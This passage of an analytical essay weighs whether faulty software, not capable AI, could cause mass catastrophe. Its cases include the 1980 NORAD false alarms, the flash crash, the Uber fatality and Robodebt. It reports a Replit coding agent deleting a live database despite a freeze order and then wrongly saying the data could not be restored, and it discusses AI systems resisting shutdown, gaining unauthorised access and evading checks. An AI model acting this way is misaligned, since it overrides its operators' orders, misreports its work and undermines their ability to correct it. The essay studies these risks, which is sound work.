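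The false alarms of June 1980 began with a chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to confirm that the lines were working. This message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, in the equipment that assembled these messages, began randomly changing some of the zeros to twos.

At about 2.25 am on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first warning, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles and later 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly already landed. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false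 alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs this sequence from declassified documents that differ on some details.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reported that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between posts. Above all, the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some of this sensor data directly, bypassing the faulty chip, but NORAD had no screen showing what it was sending to everyone else.

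Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had judged the warning false. Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings came back, and Strategic Air Command had its crews start their engines again. Podvig finds this hard to excuse, because everyone already knew the system was producing errors. NORAD later removed the missile count from the test message and installed a screen to display its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

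Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and the computers misclassified it as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing.

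Specialists disagree about how much depended on Petrov. By some accounts, Soviet policy was to launch as soon as a warning arrived, in which case his judgement may have prevented a war. By others, Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, and at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm before anyone acted on it. If so, a mistake by Petrov would probably not have started a war.

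### How close did the alarms come?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war in June 1980. Their figures partly support this, because they show that the system routinely rejected false alarms. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the command posts held about 3,850 conferences to discuss sensor readings or changes to the sensors. They held only four at the next level, which brings in senior commanders, and none at the highest, which brings in the president.

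Podvig is less reassured, because the officers gave a lot of weight to a screen full of random numbers, as their procedures required, even though they had satellite and radar data showing no attack. He doubts that keeping a person "in the loop" guarantees much when that person is working through a checklist. If the screen had shown an AI system's assessment of the situation, he adds, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the system had reached that assessment.

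The National Security Archive summarises criticisms by Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist. He argues that officers might have launched bombers, "or worse", if a false alarm had come during a crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. He also objects to blaming cheap chips and careless individuals for organisational failures. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, likewise attributed NORAD's computer problems mainly to poor planning and management. In 1985 it told Congress that false events were still occurring.

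Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, once received a night-time call reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was a minute away from waking the president when another call cancelled the warning. Brzezinski believed the president would have had three to seven minutes to decide how to respond. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

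For a faulty warning to start a nuclear war, independent sensors would have to fail or be ignored, duty officers and their commanders would have to believe the warning, and a national leader would have to order a launch. If these four safeguards worked independently and each let through one false alarm in 100, only one in 100 million would get past them all. But a crisis can weaken all of them at once. If fear of an attack made each one let through half of all false alarms, one in 16 would get through.

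These invented figures show why the calm outcomes of 1979 and 1980 are poor evidence about what would happen in a crisis. The argument that ordinary faults can suffice also remains fairly strong at this scale. A broken chip could contribute to millions of deaths, but only because governments had already built the weapons, kept them ready and planned to decide within minutes whether to use them.

### The 2010 flash crash

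Financial markets can also turn a modest error into a large one within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then quickly recovered. Regulators traced the fall to a program that a fund manager was using to sell E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

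High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first but began selling them after about nine minutes. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which added volume without adding lasting buyers. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

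In the last part of the fall, the price dropped 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds as several participants sold 1,100 contracts, according to Senate testimony from CME, which runs the exchange (Duffy, 2010). Automatic safety software then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Buyers returned, and prices began to recover.

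CME Group (2010) credited its pause with the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but the timing fits, because the pause came just as the contract reached its lowest price of the day. The selling program kept selling until 2.51, while the market was rising, so the recovery did not begin because the program stopped.

*The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's records of individual trades, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. It cites a survey in which more than 80 per cent of US financial advisers blamed heavy reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. The study and the advisers can both be partly right. Each program's output becomes another's input, so the market may behave abnormally even when each program behaves normally. In the terms of the first model, R rose above 1 for a few minutes, until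 the pause brought it back down.

A similar fault could cause a mass catastrophe only if the pause failed, exchanges let mistaken trades stand, prices stayed low long enough to bankrupt banks and interrupt payments, and governments and central banks failed to support the banks. A price that recovers in minutes does little lasting damage, however large the paper loss. A long freeze on payments could pass the damage threshold, but it would kill a million people only slowly, through poverty and hunger, which would give governments time to respond.

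### Long blackouts and automated weapons

A long regional power failure is a more plausible way for a fault in civilian software to kill many people. Electricity runs the pumps that supply water, the refrigerators that store food and medicines, and the telephone networks people use to call for help. But the 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people, and a blackout of that size would have to kill one in 50 of them to cause a million deaths.

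Software that wrongly disconnects power stations will not kill millions by itself, because engineers can reconnect them within days. The fault would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or something else would have to prevent engineers from restarting the grid. Backup generators would also have to run out of fuel, water and food deliveries stop, and help from unaffected regions fail or come too late. A single fault that hits several regions is much more dangerous than a more severe failure in one of them, because fewer unaffected regions are left to help.

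The damage threshold is much easier to reach. By the highest estimate, the 2003 blackout caused a tenth of that much damage in a few days, so a blackout lasting several weeks across the same area could plausibly pass the threshold.

Automated weapons could react to one another as the trading programs did. Suppose two hostile countries each have drones that move closer when the other side's drones do, and fire when they detect an attack. A sensor error could make one drone fire, and the other side's drones would correctly detect an attack and fire back. The weapons on both sides would only be following their instructions, and the exchange could happen too fast for the officers supervising it to intervene.

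No authority can pause both sides in a war the way a stock exchange can pause all its traders. Each government would have to stop its own weapons while the other side's were still firing. Journalists raised a version of this problem in 1980, according to the National Security Archive, when they asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and cause a chain reaction, and an official would not rule it out.

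Automated weapons would also need great destructive power to kill millions. A clash between small drones might kill hundreds before commanders intervened, which would make it a large disaster. It could kill far more only if governments let the weapons fire without human approval and then failed to halt the fighting, or if the clash drew in nuclear forces. The Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear forces with a system called Perimeter, which the National Security Archive describes as semi-automatic. The last safeguard against a fault was a few people in a bunker, who could launch a nuclear strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership.

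### Many small harms or one overwhelming event

So far, each route has started with a single fault in an otherwise working society. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) considers what happens when society is already in trouble. In the usual view, which she calls the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. For example, a superintelligent system takes over computers, factories and power supplies in pursuit of some goal, and each gain makes it harder to stop.

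Her alternative is the *accumulative* hypothesis, in which smaller harms from many AI systems build up and weaken the institutions that would normally contain a shock. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to serious harm.

She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because people don't trust official information. Errors in other AI systems disrupt hospitals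 and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One explanation, using the cascade model, is that the accumulated harms raise R rather than cause the collapse directly. A power failure that would once have been contained now sets off a financial crisis because markets are already unstable, and the financial crisis sets off violence because trust has already gone. This is plausible, and treating society's ability to cope as fixed is a real weakness of the usual picture.

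The scenario gives less support to the view that ordinary faults are enough. A deliberate attack triggers the collapse, and governments, criminals and propagandists do much of the earlier damage on purpose. The AI systems also come close to transformative capability, since they have displaced two-fifths of pre-2025 jobs and maintain themselves. The scenario shows how a catastrophe could happen without a superintelligence seizing control, but not how one could happen with only modest systems.

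The hypothesis is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by arguing that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. That is a reasonable research plan, but nobody has yet established how much accumulated harm would be too much. Without such a threshold, almost any period of bad news could seem to fit the hypothesis.

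### Why extinction needs a further argument

Societies have collapsed before, and people survived and built new ones. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by pointing out that today's world is much more tightly connected, so a crisis in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could reach everywhere, but not why nobody could recover from it. COVID-19 is also an awkward example, because the economies and supply chains it disrupted largely recovered. Connections also carry food, equipment and expertise to places that need them.

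About 8 billion people are alive today. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of them would be far worse than any in recorded history, but would still leave about 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany.

Sienicki and Sienicki therefore break the path to an existential catastrophe into steps. A hazard must have serious effects in the world, those effects must spread widely, and attempts to stop them must fail. The resulting catastrophe for civilisation is existential only if recovery fails too. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. Recovery means that the survivors keep, or can restore, what they need for a workable future, even if they don't rebuild today's institutions or technology.

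They also describe a route with no sudden disaster, in which people give AI systems more and more authority until they can no longer take it back. An ordinary fault might do harm along the way, but this route depends on what people delegate and why they cannot reverse it.

The hardest step to explain is how an ordinary fault could prevent humanity from recovering. A bug does not work against the people repairing the damage, as a system that opposes correction might, so the damage itself would have to make recovery impossible long after the faulty system had stopped running. Nuclear war is the most serious candidate, because smoke from burning cities might cool the climate and ruin harvests far from the fighting. A false alarm could in principle start such a war, even if the warning system had no intelligence. Whether humanity recovered would then depend on the climate, the food supply and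 the survivors.

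## Does danger depend on what a system can do or on what it is connected to?

The chip that caused the false alarms of June 1980 could do very little, but its output reached the command posts of a nuclear power. Perhaps, then, a system's capability hardly matters compared with what it is connected to. A test car, a welfare program and a coding agent are good cases for testing this idea, because all three did harm with abilities far short of transformative.

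### Three systems of modest ability

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Its sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

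The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before classifying her for a while as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as standing still, or as travelling along the next lane, when she was walking into the car's path.

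The software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The operator got no warning during that second. The car then sounded an alert and began to slow gently, but it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber's design allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a crash, not just make one less severe.

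Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The software also had time to stop the car. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car needed about 140 feet to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed, and it was still 243 feet from the woman when the software was labelling her a vehicle in the next lane.

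Australia's government ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The program used no sensors or machine learning. According to Services Australia, the agency responsible for welfare payments, it calculated some debts from average income when a person's reported income did not match the tax office's records. It divided the person's pay evenly among the fortnights in a period, although benefits depended on what the person had actually earned in each one.

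Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. Her pay averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The program would treat her as having earned that much in each fortnight she was on benefits, and could demand money back. Self-Employed Australia, which reposted part of the official inquiry's report, says recipients had to go online to explain a discrepancy, and the averaging went ahead if they did not respond.

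*Accountability and justice*, a report calling for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them to repay almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but that the government continued it until November 2019 and did not settle a class action and cut the debts based on income averaging to zero until 2020. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals had repeatedly rejected income averaging in the meantime.

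AECL left the Therac-25 running because it did not believe the machine was at fault. In Australia, people had repeatedly told the government about the fault in its system.

The most capable of the three systems did the least damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

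The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he restored it by hand. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's quick-start guide described the restore function that the agent had said would not work. SaaStr's account calls the false statement deception, but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. That lack of access is a more mundane explanation and may well be enough to explain the error. The agent's later claim that it had panicked is weak evidence for either explanation, because a language model can write a plausible confession whatever the cause of the error.

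The agent could destroy live data because Replit kept test data and live data in the same database. Replit has since separated them, which reduced the agent's access to live data without changing its judgement. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now edits a development database, but publishing the app applies changes in that database's structure, including deleted columns and tables, to the live one.

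A simple averaging rule thus affected hundreds of thousands of people, while an agent that could write whole applications caused one company some lost work and a difficult week. Three hand-picked cases cannot show that ability and harm are unrelated, but they do show that a system with little ability can still do a lot of harm. None of the three was clearly a large disaster. Robodebt came closest to the $1 billion threshold. Its debts had a face value of more than a billion US dollars, but victims paid only A$752 million, or roughly half a billion US dollars. That figure leaves out their distress, which was severe but is hard to value in money.

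### How much does AI already control?

A connection to power, water or transport systems would matter far more than a connection to a company's database. It also matters whether a program can act on its own or only advise an operator. Many arrangements lie in between, such as a program that closes a valve unless an operator objects within a minute. If the operator is too busy to respond in time, that may amount to control.

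Self-driving cars are the clearest example of AI in control, because they steer and brake without human approval. They have improved a great deal since the Tempe crash. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes them as safer than human drivers and treats resistance to them as an example of excessive attachment to the status quo.

There is much less evidence for power and water. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) writes that AI systems now triage patients, route freight, approve loans and support military logistics. That list mixes systems that advise with systems that control, and it doesn't show how often a person confirms the decision. Stix and colleagues (2025) described the riskiest uses mostly as future ones. They expected economic and strategic pressure to push AI into areas that were still too complex or costly for wide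 use. Of the 12 concrete scenarios they studied, two were infrastructure disasters, and both were imaginary. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline.

In power and water, AI probably mostly advises, while conventional software controls the equipment, as it has for decades. This judgement is based on scattered evidence and could be out of date for particular utilities. It is also only partly reassuring, because the bug behind the 2003 blackout was in a program that only sounded alarms and left people to decide what to do. Advice that operators depend on can do as much harm as control when it is wrong or when it silently stops, as it did in Ohio.

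AI can also affect a power station without being connected to it. The rushed security repairs described earlier, which may have contributed to the November 2026 outages, began when AI models found flaws in other people's software.

### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula separates the effects of ability, exposure and supervision:

expected harm = decisions × fault rate × share of faults not caught × damage per fault

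A more capable system usually has a lower fault rate. Exposure determines how many decisions the system makes and how much damage each fault can do. The share of faults not caught depends mainly on the people and equipment around it. With invented figures for a year's work, two systems might compare like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fault rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
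| Expected faults | 10 | 100 |
| Share not caught | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Expected uncaught faults | 1 | 50 |
| Damage per uncaught fault | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Expected harm | $10,000 | $50 million |

System B has a tenth of System A's fault rate but does 5,000 times as much harm. To reduce the harm to System A's level through reliability alone, its makers would have to cut the fault rate to 1 in 50 million. Restoring the checks so that they again catch 90 per cent of the faults would achieve part of that reduction far more cheaply, cutting the expected harm to $10 million.

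The figures for B are worse because people trust it. They might hand a million important decisions to a program that fails once in ten thousand times, but they wouldn't hand them to one that fails once in a thousand. They also watch the more reliable program less. The NTSB attributed the Uber operator's distraction to "automation complacency", the tendency of people who supervise a machine to stop paying attention when it usually works. Supervisors of a better machine have fewer reasons to look up and get less practice at stepping in. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes related "risks of scale". It dismisses fears of an AI apocalypse as closer to science fiction, but warns that AI lets people do things, including harmful things, in greater volumes and faster than ever before.

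The formula doesn't show whether improving a system makes the world more dangerous, because it leaves out what would have happened otherwise. If people had made B's million decisions with a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 and the same weak checks, the expected harm would have been $500 million, so B would have prevented nine-tenths of it. Likewise, if Kapoor and colleagues are right, a city that adopts self-driving cars will have more deaths caused by software but fewer road deaths overall.

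An average can also be the same for many small losses and one enormous one. System B's $50 million consists of about 50 separate losses, none of them close to a large disaster. A system with a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing $100 billion in damage has the same expected harm, but it could cause a mass catastrophe. The chance of one enormous loss grows when many organisations share the faulty part. Robodebt's errors were linked in a similar way on a smaller scale, since every wrongful debt came from the same rule.

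Recipients, lawyers and tribunals identified the fault in Robodebt for years, but the harm continued. The formula therefore works only if a fault counts as caught when someone with the authority to stop the harm does so in time, and not before.

### Limiting what a system can reach

Stix and colleagues want governments to start with exposure because experts agree on so little about capability. Anyone can check today whether an AI system has an email account, but researchers have not settled which abilities it would need to escape human control, which simpler abilities make these up, or how much of each would be dangerous. They disagree, for example, about whether a system would have to be able to copy itself. Several abilities might also be dangerous only in combination, while company safety thresholds usually treat them one at a time.

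Their framework covers the three parts of exposure, starting with *deployment context*, which is a system's setting and purpose. They regard a context as high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and if failures tend to cascade because the surroundings are complex and there is little time to respond. Critical infrastructure and military operations are obvious examples. The framework also includes AI research, where a faulty system could affect its successors.

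Stix and colleagues call the resources a system can reach *affordances* and the actions people authorise *permissions*. A system may have one without the other, such as access to a social media site without permission to post there. For each affordance, they propose that the operator ask whether the task needs it, then work through everything it would make possible. Access to the controls of a cloud computing account, for example, could let a system allocate itself more resources or raise its own level of access. They would forbid a few deployments whatever the benefits, such as giving a system direct control of nuclear weapons.

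This is sensible advice, and following it would have prevented the Replit deletion, because an agent building an app had no need for write access to live records. But the incident also shows that a permission is a reliable limit only if something other than the AI system enforces it. Lemkin had withdrawn the agent's permission to change anything, but only by telling it so. The agent ignored the instruction, and SaaStr's account says that nobody could enforce a true freeze on Replit's platform at the time.

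The Uber crash is a harder case for the framework, because Uber had limited what its software could do. The software could not brake hard during the one-second delay, or when hard braking would only soften a collision. Uber meant these limits to protect people from the software's false alarms. But such limits make people safer only when someone else is ready to do what the software can't, and Uber relied on an operator who was not watching. As NTSB found, this made the car more dangerous.

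Saparning would write this concern with exposure into law by having regulators license each deployment of an AI system, much as they certify aircraft, rather than approve a model for every use at once. Each deployment would receive five scores, for risk, alignment with human aims, effects on outsiders, human control and the quality of its records. A single score below the minimum for that use and country would block the deployment, however high the average. An excellent medical model could therefore be refused a licence for a hospital that had no way to override it. Regulators could also revoke a licence after an accident.

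The idea fits the evidence from the Therac-20 and Therac-25, which shared a coding error that was lethal only in the Therac-25. However, Saparning has not shown that anyone could score a rare fault before it occurs, and AECL's own risk estimate for its machine was worthless. A licence also does not help if the authorities who could revoke it want the system to keep running, which is a risk when the government is the operator, as it was for Robodebt.

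### Could a pure malfunction cause loss of control?

Stix and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that a "pure malfunction" could cause a loss of control even without misaligned goals. If they are right, an ordinary fault might contribute to the worst outcomes as well as to blackouts and crashes.

They argue that capabilities will keep improving and that companies and governments will have growing reasons to use AI in high-stakes settings with fewer restrictions. Society will then probably reach the condition described earlier, which they call a *state of vulnerability* and compare to sitting on a powder keg. In that state, any malfunction could trigger a catastrophe, so every deployment carries that risk.

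The argument depends heavily on the state of vulnerability, which by definition already contains an AI system with "sufficient capabilities to cause" a loss of control. The claim is therefore that a bug could *trigger* a catastrophe in a highly capable system, and it doesn't support the view that a bug could do the same in a weak one. If anything, it makes capability a necessary condition.

It is also unclear how the spark would work. The example of a pure malfunction comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what a very rare string of letters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. Such an error in a system that controls a dam could do terrible damage once. But a bug does not work against the people trying to stop it, so it is hard to see how those people would lose control for good.

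An ordinary fault could lead to catastrophe by disabling the mechanism people use to shut the system down, or by causing a single act that no one can undo. It might also give the system a harmful aim, as when a flipped sign during training made a version of GPT-2 write offensive text. A catastrophe of this last kind would start with a bug but happen because the system pursued a misaligned goal. How strongly it would support the view that ordinary faults suffice depends on whether one attributes the catastrophe to the bug or to the goal.

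The prediction that a loss of control will eventually happen is also weaker than it looks. If each deployment carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 deployments is about 63 per cent. If the chance per deployment is 1 in a million, the total is about 1 per cent. And if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every year, the total chance stays below 2 per cent however long people use AI. Stix and colleagues conclude that most of the paths they map lead to a loss of control, but counting paths doesn't show how likely each one is. They appeal instead to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against a grave danger even when the evidence for it is incomplete.

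Ordinary software faults have already done enough damage to reach the lower limit of bounded loss of control, and a pure malfunction in a powerful, well-connected system could plausibly do more. For strict loss of control, which is permanent, these faults show only that a pure malfunction is hard to rule out as a cause.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the importance of exposure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people should think of AI as a tool that, like electricity or the internet, can transform society while remaining under human control. They object to viewing AI as something like a separate species, and they consider "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, incoherent.

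They argue in part that the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay. A mediocre official who can stop a city's trains has more power than a brilliant adviser with no budget or staff. Power in this sense is broader than exposure, since a system might use its abilities to gain access it did not start with. But today's systems get most of their power from what people connect them to.

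On this view, what matters is how much power people hand over, and they can hand it over slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, and predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They present this as a worldview rather than something they have proved, and as the middle of the range of outcomes they think possible.

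They gave more weight to capability in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, although they report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. They still think human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI with human aims is only one part. They say the most neglected defence is resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

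The case for resilience is strong whichever side of the debate is right, because backup supplies and manual controls reduce the damage from a bug, an attack or a misaligned agent. The prediction that people will hand over power slowly is less certain. Aviation and nuclear power have regulators who can delay a new machine for years. Lemkin needed no regulator's approval to use a coding agent with access to live data, and he had one within days. Institutions may not slow the handover where software can grant other software access at the click of a button.

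Human control is also not the same thing as safety. People had full control of Robodebt from its first day to its last.

### Exposure that nobody granted

A capable enough system might extend its exposure without people's consent, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. Stix and colleagues allow for this in their second route to a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system exploits security flaws to reach resources its operators never meant it to have, or manipulates badly informed users into granting it more. They accept that their framework might fail against such a system. The possibility is no longer purely theoretical, since AI agents broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026.

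If a system can gain access it was not given, its exposure depends partly on its capability. An operator could list everything the averaging rule in Robodebt could reach, because a rule cannot gain new access. For a skilled hacking agent, the same list would cover only the access it starts with. How much further the agent gets depends on how well other people have defended their systems, and the operator may know little about that.

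The expected-harm formula also fails for a system with a harmful aim, because it assumes that faults fall on decisions more or less at random and that the system does nothing to avoid detection. Suppose that 100 of System B's million decisions could each do $1 billion in damage. With a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that an ordinary fault affects any of the 100 is about 1 per cent, and a check might still catch it. A system with a harmful aim could choose one of the 100 and wait until nobody was checking, and its low fault rate on other decisions would make people trust it more.

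Narayanan and Kapoor's defenders can answer that a system without permission to use the internet has to get past a barrier before it can use its abilities there, and that good security makes this harder for AI agents, as it does for human criminals. They are right that a powerful model on a sealed computer is as harmless as the one imagined at the start, whatever its abilities. But a sealed model is also of little use, and the pressures that Stix and colleagues describe push companies to connect their models to other systems. A model may then need only one badly secured connection to cause harm.

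A weak system can cause a large disaster with only the exposure people give it, as MCAS did. Exposure that a system gains for itself matters more as the imagined harm grows, because people guard the most dangerous equipment most closely and rarely connect it to software they distrust. It matters most once people notice the danger and start cutting connections, because an agent that found its own way into a power grid might find another, while a program that is merely faulty would stay disconnected.

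## Why is advanced capability thought necessary for the worst outcomes?

A capable agent's ability to get around people's attempts to stop it is the basis of the main argument that only advanced systems could cause the worst outcomes. The argument has four premises:

1. People usually notice a failure and stop it before it becomes a mass or existential catastrophe.
2. A failure gets past them only if it is too fast, widespread or irreversible to stop, or if the system itself acts to prevent correction.
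3. A system can act to prevent correction only if it can make plans and carry them out competently.
4. At the scale in question, no ordinary failure is too fast, widespread or irreversible to stop.

If all four are true, a catastrophe on that scale requires a capable system. A convenient name for this is the *argument from correctability*.

The fourth premise is more plausible for larger catastrophes. It is plainly false for large disasters, as the 737 MAX crashes showed, and doubtful for mass catastrophes, given the dangers of false nuclear alarms and long blackouts. It is much more plausible for existential catastrophes, because the damage itself would have to rule out recovery. Even then, capability is strictly necessary only if humanity would recover from a nuclear war started by a broken chip.

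The second premise doesn't cover cases in which people notice a failure, could stop it, and choose not to, as Australia's government did for years with Robodebt. This gap matters less as the harm grows, since few governments would knowingly let a program kill a million of their own citizens. But it matters more if people gradually hand over authority to AI systems, because somebody may benefit from continuing at each step.

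Some simple systems are also hard to stop. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread faster than people delete it. But its author chose its methods in advance, so it cannot switch to new ones once engineers have closed the flaw it exploits. The third premise is therefore easier to defend in a weaker form, which is that a system must be able to change its methods to keep defeating people who change theirs.

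*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls the damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown "passive". Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Capable AI systems that sought power would be adversaries, and might be smarter than the people trying to contain them.

### Why a system might avoid shutdown

A system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival, because self-preservation is useful for achieving almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, traces the idea to work by Steve Omohundro in 2008.

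Suppose a robot's only aim is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 95 to 100 per cent. But if tampering with the switch has a 10 per cent chance of spoiling the delivery, the robot does better to leave it alone. The incentive to resist shutdown can therefore be small enough for other risks to outweigh it. It also has no effect on a robot that cannot predict that people might switch it off, or cannot work out how to stop them, so the argument applies only to systems capable of both.

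The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into two claims. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review both, along with the main objections, in *Artificial Intelligence*. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Even a system that only wanted to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computing. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily have decent aims.

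Critics dispute both claims. Dmitri Gallow examined the proposed subgoals separately and found some more plausible than others. Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control its successor's goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also reflect on its goals and revise the foolish ones. Bales and colleagues reply that people have often threatened large parts of humanity without such reflection.

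Ben Goertzel objects that safety depends on the goals AI systems actually acquire, which are not a random sample of possible goals. A system that aims only to answer the current question loses nothing if someone turns it off afterward. A system working on a project that takes months has a much stronger reason to preserve itself.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. The robot can act at once, shut itself down, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is not certain what that is.

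Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Shut itself down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

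This reassuring result depends on several assumptions. One is that the robot does not value its task for its own sake. A robot that valued delivering coffee in that way would treat a human reaching for the switch as an obstacle rather than a source of information about what is best. The robot must also be uncertain about the value of its action, because if it is sure that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting.

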